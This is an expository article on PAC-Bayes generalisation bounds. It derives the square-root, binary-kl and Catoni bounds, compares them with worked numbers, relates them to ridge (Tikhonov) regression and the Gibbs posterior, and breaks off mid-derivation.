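# Deriving learning algorithms from PAC-Bayes bounds, and the link to Tikhonov (ridge) regularisation

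## What a PAC-Bayes bound says, and what ridge regression does

A PAC-Bayes bound is an inequality from statistical learning theory that puts an upper limit on the average error a randomised predictor will make on new data. The limit is the predictor's average error on the training data plus a penalty. The penalty depends on two probability distributions over predictors, one that the learner fixed before seeing the data and one that it chose afterwards, and is larger the more the two distributions differ. The learner can compute the limit from the training data alone, so it can train by choosing the distribution with the smallest limit. Ridge regression, also known as Tikhonov regularisation, is an older method for fitting linear models. It adds to the training loss a multiple of the squared distance between the weights and a reference point. With suitable Gaussian distributions, the PAC-Bayes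 penalty becomes the same squared distance.

### Learning from a sample

Suppose a learner has n examples, each a pair of an input x and a label y, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it. The usual assumption is that these examples and future ones are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. A predictor h turns inputs into labels. A loss function scores each prediction against the true label, and for now the loss lies between 0 and 1. The standard case is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The true risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example, and the empirical risk R̂(h) is its average loss on the n training examples. The goal is to find a predictor with small R(h), but the learner can only compute R̂(h).

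For a single predictor chosen in advance, this is not much of a problem. R̂(h) is then an average of n independent numbers whose mean is R(h), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the last term is about 0.039.

Hoeffding's inequality does not rule out overfitting when the learner uses the same examples to choose h and to measure its empirical risk, because h then depends on the data. Suppose there are 1,000 predictors, each of which answers yes or no by a coin flip, and a training set of ten examples. There is about a 62% chance that at least one predictor gets all ten right. If the learner picks that one, its empirical risk is 0 but its true risk is still one half, which is overfitting.

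*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) shows that, for a finite set of M predictors, replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ) makes the inequality hold for all of them at once, and so for whichever one the learner chooses. The extra ln M has a modest effect. With a million candidates, the term in the example rises from 0.039 to about 0.092. But a linear model has infinitely many possible weight vectors, which makes ln M useless, so PAC-Bayes replaces it with a different term.

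Statements of this kind are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, after work by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. "Probably" refers to the 1 − δ. Shawe-Taylor (2021), in *An Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory and PAC-Bayesian Analysis*, calls δ "the probability of being misled by the training set". This probability is over the draw of the sample. Once the sample is drawn, the inequality either holds or fails, and the learner cannot tell which. "Approximately correct" made most sense in Valiant's own setting, where, as Alquier explains, some predictor in the set is perfect. The learner's risk then comes close to the correct value, zero. Valiant also required learning to take only polynomial time. That condition has since been dropped, and Guedj (2019), in *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning*, uses the acronym for any risk bound that holds with high probability.

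### Prior, posterior and the cost of moving between them

The "Bayes" in the name comes from having the learner choose a probability distribution over predictors instead of a single predictor. The learner fixes a prior distribution P without using the data that enter the bound, then can pick any distribution as the posterior Q after seeing those data.

The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics but are a little misleading here. A Bayesian prior expresses a belief about which hypotheses are likely, and Bayes' rule combines that belief with a statistical model of the data to give exactly one posterior. In PAC-Bayes, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes, the rules of Bayesian inference need not connect the two distributions. If the prior favours the wrong predictors, the bound still holds but is looser. The learner can therefore choose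 the prior P for convenience. For example, Guedj mentions priors that put more mass on sparse predictors, which use only a few of the inputs, and the learner can use such a prior without believing that the truth is sparse.

To predict with a distribution Q, the learner draws a fresh h from Q for each new input and predicts with that h. *Mixtures of Transparent Local Models* (2026) and much of the literature call this the Gibbs predictor. A Bayesian would more often average the predictions of all the h under the posterior. R(Q) is the average of R(h) over h drawn from Q, and R̂(Q) is the same average of R̂(h). These are averages of losses, not the loss of an averaged prediction, so a bound on R(Q) applies only to the randomised predictor. In *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, McAllester (2003) expected averaging to perform better than random drawing, but had no better guarantee for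 it and left the question open.

What remains is a measure of how far Q has moved from P. PAC-Bayes bounds mostly use the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = the expectation, over h drawn from Q, of ln( Q(h) / P(h) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. In Bayesian statistics, it measures the information gained by moving from prior to posterior. In a PAC-Bayes bound, it acts as a penalty on choosing a Q that differs from P.

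A case with two predictors shows how the charge behaves. Let P give each of them probability 1/2, and let Q give them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

Swapping P and Q gives 0.511, so the order of the arguments matters and KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If Q puts all its mass on the first predictor, the second term is zero and the first is ln(1/0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

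The last calculation works for any countable set of predictors. If the posterior Q puts all its mass on a single predictor h, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)). This is about 4.6 for a predictor with prior probability 1/100, and about 0.01 for one with prior probability 0.99. If P spreads its mass evenly over M predictors, the KL term is ln M for each of them, as in the finite case above. KL thus generalises ln M by letting the learner choose beforehand which predictors get a smaller term. Since the prior probabilities must add up to 1, a smaller term for some predictors means a larger term for others.

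A Gaussian prior over weight vectors assigns probability zero to each individual vector, so for a posterior Q fixed on one vector the formula gives ln(1/0), which is infinite. To get a finite bound from such a prior, the learner must spread Q over many vectors. This is the technical reason for the randomness, and it matters for the comparison with ridge regression, which returns one weight vector.

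### One bound for every posterior

A common form of the bound, due to David McAllester, appears in the 2019 tutorial slides of Guedj and Shawe-Taylor (2019), *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning*. Fix a prior P and a δ between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples, the following inequality holds for all posteriors Q simultaneously:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ) ] / (2n) ).

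The true risk of the Gibbs predictor is at most its empirical risk plus a penalty that grows with the KL divergence of Q from the prior P and shrinks as the sample grows. If Q equals P, the learner has learned nothing, the KL divergence is zero, and the inequality is a slightly loose version of the Hoeffding bound for a predictor chosen in advance. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) describes the general pattern as starting from a guarantee for one fixed randomised predictor, the prior, and extending it to all the others by adding a penalty for the change of distribution.

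With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.06 when KL is 0, 0.08 when KL is 4.6, and 0.23 when KL is 100. When KL is 2,000, the penalty exceeds 1, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate is always at most 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the PAC-Bayes inequality holds for all posteriors Q simultaneously, including one the learner finds by trying thousands and keeping the best. If the inequality held with probability 1 − δ only for each Q separately, it would not cover a Q chosen after looking at the data, for the same reason that Hoeffding's inequality did not protect the learner with the coin-flipping predictors. The learner can also calculate every term on the right-hand side, and so can legitimately learn by searching for the Q that makes that side smallest. The minimum is itself a risk certificate, an upper bound on the true risk of the chosen Q at confidence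 1 − δ.

For example, a search of this kind might involve 100 training examples, δ = 0.05, and two predictors with equal prior probability. The first predictor makes 10 errors on the training set and the second makes 12.

| Weight of Q on the first predictor | Empirical risk of Q | KL(Q‖P) | Penalty | Bound on true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.693 | 0.183 | 0.303 |
| 0.5 (the prior) | 0.110 | 0 | 0.173 | 0.283 |
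| 0.8 | 0.104 | 0.193 | 0.176 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.693 | 0.183 | 0.283 |

A mixture has the smallest bound in the table. Two extra errors in a hundred are weak evidence against the second predictor, so putting all the weight on the first raises the KL term more than it lowers the empirical risk. The gain from mixing is tiny with two predictors, but McAllester points out that it can be large when Q spreads over exponentially many predictors with similar training error, as with mixtures of pruned decision trees.

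If the learner stops the search early or gets stuck at a poor Q, the inequality still holds for that Q, but its right-hand side is larger than at the best Q. The theorem does not apply, however, if the learner adjusts the prior P after looking at the same examples.

### Where PAC-Bayes came from

Bayesians had suspected a link between the "evidence" for a model (the probability it assigns to the observed data) and how well the model generalises. *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) made the first formal connection, according to Shawe-Taylor's slides *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*. The 1997 bound used the volume of the largest sphere that fits inside the version space (the set of predictors consistent with all the training data) and depended on the dimension of the space.

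The name PAC-Bayes and the modern form of the bounds come from McAllester. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) proved a bound for countable classes that grows with ln(1/P(h)) for a predictor h, and another for a predictor drawn at random from a subset of the class, with the prior rescaled to that subset. A second conference paper, in 1999, allowed arbitrary posteriors, and its 2003 journal version gave a shorter proof that uses an idea of Robert Schapire. McAllester wanted the designer of an algorithm to be able to put real knowledge into a prior and still have a guarantee that holds even if that knowledge is wrong, as the abstract of the first paper's journal version (McAllester, 1999) makes clear.

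McAllester already used the 1998 inequality to justify an algorithm that selects the predictor with the smallest right-hand side, which is the bound. Twenty years later, in a tutorial at the machine learning conference ICML, Guedj and Shawe-Taylor presented minimising the bound as a general recipe, a "principled strategy to obtain new learning algorithms". By then there were practical tools for the minimisation, such as stochastic gradient descent, and many bounds to minimise.

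### Ridge regression

Ridge regression has a separate history and needs no probability distribution over predictors. Linear regression predicts a real-valued label as a weighted sum of the inputs. Put the n inputs into the rows of a matrix X and the labels into a vector y. Ordinary least squares then chooses the weight vector w with the smallest ‖y − Xw‖², the sum of squared errors. Ridge regression minimises

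‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w − w0‖²,

where α is a positive number and w0 is a reference point, most often the zero vector. Setting the gradient to zero gives the solution in one line:

w = w0 + (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀ(y − Xw0).

A very small α barely changes the least-squares fit if that fit is unique, and a very large α keeps the weights close to w0.

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov developed penalties of this type, most famously in papers of 1963, to deal with ill-posed problems, which have no solution, many solutions, or a solution that changes greatly when the data change slightly. Least squares has the last of these problems when two inputs are nearly copies of each other. For instance, if two examples have inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) and labels 2 and 2.01, the exact fit has weights (1, 1). Changing the second label to 2.03 changes those weights to (−1, 3). With w0 = 0 and α = 0.1, the ridge weights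 only go from about (0.973, 0.978) to about (0.978, 0.984). The penalty moves the weights slightly away from the exact fit to the original data, but makes them much less sensitive to the change in the label.

Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced the method to statistics in 1970, mainly to deal with correlated inputs. They openly accepted that the shrunken weights are biased, meaning wrong on average, and proved that some positive α always gives a smaller expected squared error in the weights than least squares does. But the range of α that works depends on the true weights and the noise level, which the statistician does not know, so how to set α has been a practical question ever since.

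There is also a Bayesian reading. Suppose that the labels really are Xw plus independent Gaussian noise of variance s², and that the weights have a Gaussian prior centred on w0 with variance τ² in every direction. By Bayes' rule the negative logarithm of the posterior density is, up to a constant,

‖y − Xw‖² / (2s²) + ‖w − w0‖² / (2τ²).

Multiplying by 2s² turns this into the ridge objective with α = s²/τ². The ridge solution is therefore the most probable weight vector under the model, called the maximum a posteriori estimate. Noisier labels (larger s²) or a narrower prior (smaller τ²) give a larger α.

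The squared distance here comes from the logarithm of a Gaussian prior density, and this interpretation depends on the model. If the noise is not Gaussian, the ridge weights are still well defined, but they need not be the most probable. The calculation also does not bound the true risk. The PAC-Bayes bound above makes no assumption about the noise, but it needs a loss between 0 and 1, and squared error has no upper limit in general. Alquier allows the squared loss only where labels and predictions are bounded, a condition that linear predictors with Gaussian weights do not meet.

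## Choosing a bound to minimise

The square-root bound is one of many PAC-Bayes inequalities, and minimising a different one can give a different learning algorithm. Most of the inequalities for losses between 0 and 1 have essentially the same proof. *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2009) shows that these proofs differ only in how the gap between empirical and true risk is measured.

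### The general theorem

Let D(a, b) be any convex function of two numbers between 0 and 1. It measures how far an empirical risk a is from a true risk b, and 2(a − b)² is a simple example. Fix the prior P and δ before drawing the sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q simultaneously,

D( R̂(Q), R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(M/δ) ] / n,

where M is the expectation of exp( n D(R̂(h), R(h)) ) over both the training sample and a predictor h drawn from P.

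M is a constant that depends on neither Q nor the observed sample. It is large if predictors drawn from the prior often have training errors far from their true errors. Since M depends on these unknown true errors, the theorem is useful only if D is chosen so that M has a known upper limit.

The proof has four steps.

1. **Markov's inequality.** For a given sample S, let M_S be the average of exp( n D(R̂(h), R(h)) ) over h drawn from P. M_S is never negative, and its mean over samples is M. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, M_S ≤ M/δ.

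2. **Change of measure.** An average over P is also a reweighted average over Q. M_S equals the average, over h drawn from Q, of (P(h)/Q(h)) exp( n D(R̂(h), R(h)) ). If Q leaves out some predictors that P includes, this average is smaller than M_S, which does no harm to the argument. If Q includes predictors that P rules out, KL(Q‖P) is infinite and the theorem is trivially true.

3. **Jensen's inequality for the logarithm.** The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Applied to the average over Q, this gives ln M_S ≥ −KL(Q‖P) + n × (the average of D(R̂(h), R(h)) over Q). The KL divergence enters here, as the average of the logarithm of the weights P(h)/Q(h) with its sign reversed.

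4. **Jensen's inequality for D.** Since D is convex, its average over Q is at least D( R̂(Q), R(Q) ).

Together, these steps give n D( R̂(Q), R(Q) ) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln M_S ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(M/δ). Dividing by n gives the theorem.

Only the Markov step involves chance, and it does not depend on Q. The other three steps are algebra that holds for any Q. The bound therefore holds for every posterior at once, except on a single set of samples with total probability at most δ.

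Steps 2 and 3 together show that, for any function X of the predictor, the average of X under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(the average of e^X under P). Take the earlier pair of predictors, with prior weights 0.5 and 0.5 and posterior weights 0.9 and 0.1, and let X be 2 for the first and 0 for the second. The average of X under Q is 1.8, and the right-hand side is 0.368 + 1.434 = 1.802, so these steps can be nearly tight. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, identified Markov's inequality as the loosest step of the proof.

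The prior P must not depend on the data because bounding M involves swapping its two averages, which is possible only if P is fixed. One can then average over samples first, for one predictor h at a time, and apply Hoeffding's inequality or similar results. In the earlier example with 1,000 coin-flipping predictors and ten training examples, a learner that chose P after seeing the sample could put all of P on a predictor that gets every example right, if there is one. With the function D used in the bound after next, exp(nD) would then be 2¹⁰ = 1,024, compared with a mean of about 4.7 for a prior fixed in advance.

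### The linear bound

The simplest choice of D is a multiple of the gap itself, D(a, b) = (λ/n)(b − a), for some positive λ. M is then the expectation of exp( λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) ), which Hoeffding's inequality limits to exp( λ²/(8n) ) for losses between 0 and 1. Substituting this into the theorem and dividing by λ/n gives

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ] / λ + λ/(8n).

Alquier traces this bound to a preprint by the French statistician Olivier Catoni and starts the tutorial with it because it is easy to prove and adapt. It is also convenient for designing algorithms. Only two of its terms depend on Q, so the learner has to minimise

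R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ,

which is a training loss plus a penalty, with no square roots or implicit functions. Its exact minimiser over all distributions has a simple formula, the Gibbs posterior.

A small λ makes the KL term large, and a large λ makes λ/(8n) large. The value that balances them is √( 8n [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] ), which depends on the posterior and therefore on the data. But the proof applies Markov's inequality to one value of λ at a time, and the bound may fail on different samples for λ = 100 than for λ = 500. If a learner tries both and reports the smaller bound, that bound may fail with probability greater than δ. The learner therefore has to fix λ before seeing the data, or accept a slightly larger bound that accounts for trying several values.

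### The binary-kl bound and its square-root relaxation

The gap b − a is a crude measure, because it treats all error rates alike. The number of errors a predictor makes on 1,000 examples varies much less if its true error rate is 1% than if it is 50%, so a training error of 0.01 is better evidence about the true error than a training error of 0.50. The binary KL divergence

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) )

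takes account of this. It is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. Its convexity, which the theorem needs, follows from the convexity of the KL divergence in its two arguments together, as *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) shows.

With D = kl and the zero-one loss, the calculation of M is surprisingly clean. The number of errors of h has a binomial distribution. The probability of k errors contains the factors R(h)ᵏ (1 − R(h))ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and exp( n kl(k/n‖R(h)) ) contains the same factors in its denominator. They cancel, and M becomes

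the sum over k from 0 to n of (n choose k) (k/n)ᵏ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which depends on nothing but n. The true risk has disappeared, so the learner does not need to know it.

John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved the first bound of this kind in 2001. If one replaces each term of the sum by its largest possible value, 1, one gets M ≤ n + 1, the constant in a later version by Langford. Maurer used Stirling's formula for factorials to show that the sum lies between √n and 2√n. For n = 1,000 it is about 40, against 63 for 2√n and 1,001 for n + 1. Maurer also extended the result from the zero-one loss to any loss between 0 and 1. Replacing each loss by a coin flip with the same mean can only increase the expectation of a convex function, so the zero-one loss is the worst case. The resulting bound is

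kl( R̂(Q)‖R(Q) ) ≤ K, where K = [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

Maurer's proof covers n ≥ 8, but Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) note in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* that the result can be verified for smaller n by direct calculation.

The kl bound has no λ to fix, but it doesn't give an explicit formula for the upper bound on R(Q). To get a risk certificate, the learner has to find the largest b for which kl(R̂(Q)‖b) ≤ K, usually written kl⁻¹(R̂(Q), K). A computer can find it easily by bisection, because kl(a‖b) increases as b rises above a. However, having to solve for b makes the bound more awkward to differentiate and reason about.

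Replacing kl with its lower bound from Pinsker's inequality, kl(a‖b) ≥ 2(a − b)², and solving for R(Q) gives a looser but explicit bound, R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(K/2). This is the square-root bound of the previous section. It has the form of McAllester's 1999 bound, but with better constants. As Alquier states it, the 1999 theorem has (5/2) ln n + 8 where Maurer's result gives ln(2√n), and 2n − 1 in place of 2n.

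Pinsker's inequality is accurate when a and b are near one half and poor when they are near 0. If the empirical risk is 0, kl(0‖b) is −ln(1 − b), so the kl bound gives R(Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−K), which is slightly less than K. The square-root bound gives √(K/2). If KL(Q‖P) stays fixed as the sample grows, the kl bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, while the square-root bound shrinks more slowly, almost as fast as 1/√n. This difference matters for neural networks because they often fit their training data perfectly.

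### Catoni's bound

Catoni found a bound that keeps the λ of the linear form but makes much better use of it. Germain and colleagues derive it from their theorem by trying functions of the form D(a, b) = F(b) − (λ/n)a and asking which F is best. For the zero-one loss, the mean of exp( −λ R̂(h) ) is exactly (1 − R(h) + R(h) e^(−λ/n))ⁿ. Choosing F(b) = −ln( 1 − b(1 − e^(−λ/n)) ) cancels this completely, so M = 1 and ln M = 0. Solving for R(Q) gives

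R(Q) ≤ { 1 − exp( −(λ/n) R̂(Q) − [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/n ) } / ( 1 − e^(−λ/n) ).

(Germain and colleagues write C for λ/n.)

The right-hand side of Catoni's bound increases with λ R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P), so for a given λ the same posterior minimises both it and the linear bound. A designer can therefore train by minimising this sum and report Catoni's bound as the certificate. Catoni's bound is never looser than the linear one, because the linear bound follows from it when one replaces the exact mean of exp(−λR̂(h)) with Hoeffding's upper bound on that mean.

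### A worked comparison

Suppose n = 1,000, δ = 0.05, and a learner has found a posterior with empirical risk 0.05 and KL(Q‖P) = 20. Then ln(2√n/δ) is about 7.14, and K is about 0.0271.

The square-root bound gives 0.05 + √(0.0271/2) ≈ 0.166. The kl bound gives about 0.117, since kl(0.05‖0.117) ≈ 0.027. For the same predictor and data, the kl bound reduces the gap between the certificate and the training error from 0.116 to 0.067. With the constants of McAllester's 1999 theorem, the certificate would have been about 0.205.

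The linear bound and Catoni's bound depend on the λ that the learner fixed before seeing the data:

| λ | Linear bound | Catoni's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.292 | 0.290 |
| 430 | 0.157 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.198 | 0.111 |
| 3,000 | 0.433 | 0.167 |

The linear bound is tightest near λ = 430, but even there it is well above the kl bound. Catoni's bound is tighter than the kl bound for λ between about 540 and 1,350, because it has no ln(2√n) term. Outside that range it is looser. A designer who can roughly predict the training error and KL can therefore do slightly better with Catoni's bound. Otherwise, the kl bound is safer.

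The choice of bound also affects how the learner updates the posterior. A small change in Q changes each bound by a weighted sum of the changes in R̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P), with weights that depend on the current posterior. The ratio of these weights gives the λ at which the linear objective has the same gradient direction as the bound. In the example, this λ is about 926 for the kl bound and about 466 for the square-root bound. Minimising the square-root bound therefore penalises KL about twice as heavily at this point, and tends to leave the posterior closer to the prior than the evidence warrants. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) argue in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* that an approximation to the kl bound is useful for training to the extent that it reproduces the kl bound's ratio.

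### Closed formulas closer to the kl bound

Several bounds compromise between the square-root bound, which is explicit but loose, and the kl bound. Each replaces kl with a simpler function that is never larger, or kl⁻¹ with one that is never smaller. García-Pérez and colleagues compared the common ones and added two. In the table, a is R̂(Q), and the three numerical columns use K = 0.0271 with different empirical risks.

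| Bound | Upper limit on R(Q) | a = 0 | a = 0.05 | a = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root (Pinsker) | a + √(K/2) | 0.116 | 0.166 | 0.416 |
| PAC-Bayes-quadratic | (√(a + K/2) + √(K/2))² | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.458 |
| Tolstikhin–Seldin | a + √(2aK) + 2K | 0.054 | 0.156 | 0.482 |
| Tighter refined Pinsker (2025) | (√(a + (1−a)K/2) + √((1−a)K/2))² | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.427 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin (2025) | a + √(2aK) + K | 0.027 | 0.129 | 0.455 |
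| kl bound, solved numerically | kl⁻¹(a, K) | 0.027 | 0.117 | 0.413 |

The quadratic bound comes from the inequality kl(a‖b) ≥ (b − a)²/(2b), which is stronger than Pinsker's when b is below 1/4. The refined Pinsker bound comes from a version with an extra factor of 1 − a in the denominator, which is stronger for every a above 0. The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound halves the last term of the older one. García-Pérez and colleagues prove both new inequalities by showing that the two sides are equal when b = a and that the kl side grows at least as fast as the other side as b increases.

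No single bound is tightest everywhere, but in the comparison by García-Pérez and colleagues, one of three is tightest at every combination of a and K. The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is tightest when both are small, and the tighter refined Pinsker bound is tightest when the empirical risk is large. The old square-root bound is tightest over most of the remaining area, which is the largest of the three. Algebra shows that for a below 1/4, the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is tighter than the square-root bound exactly when K < (1 − 2√a)²/2. With a = 0.05 and n = 1,000, this allows a KL of up to about 145, so the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is usually the tighter of these two for a fairly accurate classifier. At a = 0.30, the square-root bound is tighter for every K.

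Anyone copying these formulas should check the constants. Alquier's tutorial has the Tolstikhin–Seldin bound with 2n where its own derivation gives n. That slip would make the bound in the example 0.114, lower than the kl bound it is meant to relax.

A bound by Niklas Thiemann and colleagues from 2017 offers another compromise. In the notation used here it is

R(Q) ≤ { R̂(Q) + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/λ } / ( 1 − λ/(2n) ), for 0 < λ < 2n.

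For a fixed λ, this bound has the same simple objective as the linear bound. But it follows from the kl bound by algebra alone, so it holds for all λ in the range at once, and the learner may choose λ after seeing the data. In the example, the best λ is about 632, which gives 0.136, the same as the quadratic bound.

### Is there a best choice of D?

The theorem holds for any convex D, so D can be chosen to make the bound as small as possible. Foong and colleagues showed that, for a single fixed dataset, no convex function gives a smaller bound than Catoni's with the best λ for that dataset. The resulting value equals the kl bound without the ln(2√n) term, which in the example is 0.111, at λ ≈ 860. This value is not a valid certificate, because the best λ depends on the data. Foong and colleagues call the kl bound without that term the "conjectured" kl bound, and nobody had proved it when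 they wrote.

They also studied the case where D must be chosen before seeing the data, to make the bound small on average. They represented D by a small neural network constrained to be convex and optimised it numerically with n = 30. In one test, the empirical risk and KL were equally likely to be 0.30 and 1, or 0.40 and 50. No single λ suits both cases, and the kl bound was smaller on average than Catoni's with any λ. In another test, the two pairs were 0.02 and 1, and 0.05 and 2, and a single Catoni bound was nearly optimal. It was also nearly optimal on a collection of simple classification problems, where the kl bound was the loosest. But for those problems they could tune λ on 80,000 similar ones, which isn't possible with only one dataset.

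Langford asked in 2002 whether the ln(2√n) term is necessary. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (Guan, Farokhi and Zhu, 2025) illustrates the question with a posterior concentrated on one predictor h. The kl bound then contains ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ), while the simpler bound for countable sets, the Occam bound, contains ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ), so the more general theorem is slightly worse in this special case. Maurer showed that M is at least √n, which means a sharper estimate of M cannot remove the term, and concluded that a proof without it would need "a completely different path". When n is large, the answer matters little to a designer. In the example, removing the term would lower the certificate from 0.117 to 0.111.

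### What the assumptions are for

The bound on M relies on the loss lying between 0 and 1 and on the examples being independent. Independence turns the expectation of an exponential of a sum into a product of n expectations, one for each example. The range of the loss then bounds each factor.

Without a limit on the loss, the empirical risk can be far below the true risk. Suppose a predictor's loss is 1,000,000 on one example in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, so its true risk is 100. A training set of 1,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing none of the bad ones, in which case the predictor's empirical risk is 0. No formula based on the training losses alone can detect the problem. If the loss has a known upper limit c other than 1, the learner can divide the loss by c, which changes the last term of the linear bound to λc²/(8n).

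Both the boundedness and independence conditions can be weakened. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) allows each predictor's loss to have its own limit, with no common limit across predictors. Such limits typically exist when the inputs come from a bounded region, and Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each predictor separately. This matters for squared error in regression. *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (2011) extends Maurer's coin-flip comparison to sequences in which each loss can depend on earlier ones, as long as its expected value given the past stays the same. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

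### Other divergences, other penalties

KL(Q‖P) appears in all these bounds because their proofs use a change of measure and then take a logarithm. Comparing averages under P and Q in a different way produces a different penalty, and so a different algorithm.

*Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Beck, Ochs and Fadili, 2026) uses the cost of moving probability mass from P to Q, where moving a unit of mass from predictor h to predictor g costs c(h, g). This transport cost can be finite when KL is infinite, for example when Q puts all its mass on one weight vector, so the bound can cover a single deterministic predictor. The bound also requires that the squared gap between true and empirical risk differ between any two predictors by at most a constant times the cost of moving between them. Beck and colleagues stress that one has to verify this condition for each learning problem. The penalty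 vanishes with more data only if the constant shrinks as n grows, and they prove that it shrinks like 1/n for linear regression with bounded inputs, labels and weights.

*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) uses the power divergence, which depends on the average of (Q/P)^β under P for some β above 1. Its PAC-Bayes bound replaces the KL term in the earlier bounds with 1/β times the logarithm of that average. The bound allows unbounded losses if large values are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. But a learner cannot compute the reference distribution, which is the algorithm's output averaged over all possible training sets, so the bound is better suited to analysis than to training.

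The effect on the penalty is clear for two Gaussian distributions over weight vectors with the same variance τ² in every direction and centres a distance d apart. Their KL divergence is d²/(2τ²). The corresponding term from the power divergence is (β − 1)d²/(2τ²), also a multiple of d². If the cost of moving between two weight vectors is the distance between them, the transport cost is d rather than a multiple of d².

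## Finding the best posterior when nothing restricts it

For a fixed λ, the linear bound and Catoni's bound both tell the learner to minimise

R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ

over the posterior Q. If Q can be any distribution at all, this problem has an exact solution, the Gibbs posterior. Designers can seldom compute it for models with many weights, but every practical method in this family approximates it in some way.

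### The Gibbs posterior

Suppose there are finitely many predictors, each with positive prior probability. The objective is then an ordinary function of the numbers Q(h),

the sum over h of Q(h) R̂(h) + (1/λ) Q(h) ln( Q(h)/P(h) ),

and the Q(h) must be non-negative and add up to 1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to Q(h) must be the same number μ for every predictor. Otherwise the learner could lower the objective by moving a little probability from a predictor with a larger derivative to one with a smaller derivative. This μ is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the derivative gives

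R̂(h) + (1/λ) [ ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) + 1 ] = μ,

and solving for Q(h) gives P(h) exp(−λR̂(h)) times exp(λμ − 1). The last factor is the same for every h, so the constraint determines it:

Q\*(h) = P(h) exp(−λR̂(h)) / Z, where Z is the sum over h of P(h) exp(−λR̂(h)).

These probabilities are all positive, so the non-negativity constraint is also satisfied. The objective is strictly convex in Q, so Q\* is the only minimiser. Germain and colleagues used this argument in 2009 to find the minimiser of Catoni's bound.

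The Gibbs posterior starts from the prior and reduces each predictor's weight exponentially in its training loss. With the zero-one loss, each additional training error multiplies the weight by e^(−λ/n). This is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, with the empirical risk as the energy and λ as the inverse temperature. Q\* is close to the prior when λ is close to 0, and concentrates on the predictors with the smallest empirical risk as λ grows. If several predictors fit the training data perfectly, the limit is the prior restricted to those predictors and rescaled, which is the kind of posterior used in McAllester's 1998 theorem about subsets.

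Minimising the square-root or kl bound also gives a Gibbs posterior. Its λ is the value for which the linear objective's gradient at Q points in the same direction as the bound's. Since this λ depends on Q, the learner has to solve for both together. In the earlier table for two predictors with 10 and 12 errors, the best mixture puts about 80% of the weight on the better predictor and is the Gibbs posterior with λ ≈ 70.

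### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

A linear model or a neural network has a continuum of weight vectors, and for these the Lagrange argument needs more care. A formula due to Donsker and Varadhan avoids the difficulty. For any bounded function X of the predictor,

ln( the average of e^X under P ) = the maximum over Q of [ the average of X under Q − KL(Q‖P) ].

The proof of the general PAC-Bayes theorem already used half of this, namely that the left side is at least as large as the bracket for every Q. The formula adds that some Q makes them equal. To prove it, as Alquier does, let G be the distribution that reweights P by e^X, so that G(h) = P(h) e^X(h) / (the average of e^X under P). Writing out the definition of KL gives

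KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) − (the average of X under Q) + ln( the average of e^X under P ).

The left side is never negative and is zero only when Q = G, which proves the formula and shows where the maximum lies.

Now put X = −λR̂. Then G is the Gibbs posterior Q\*, the average of e^X under P is Z, and dividing by λ gives

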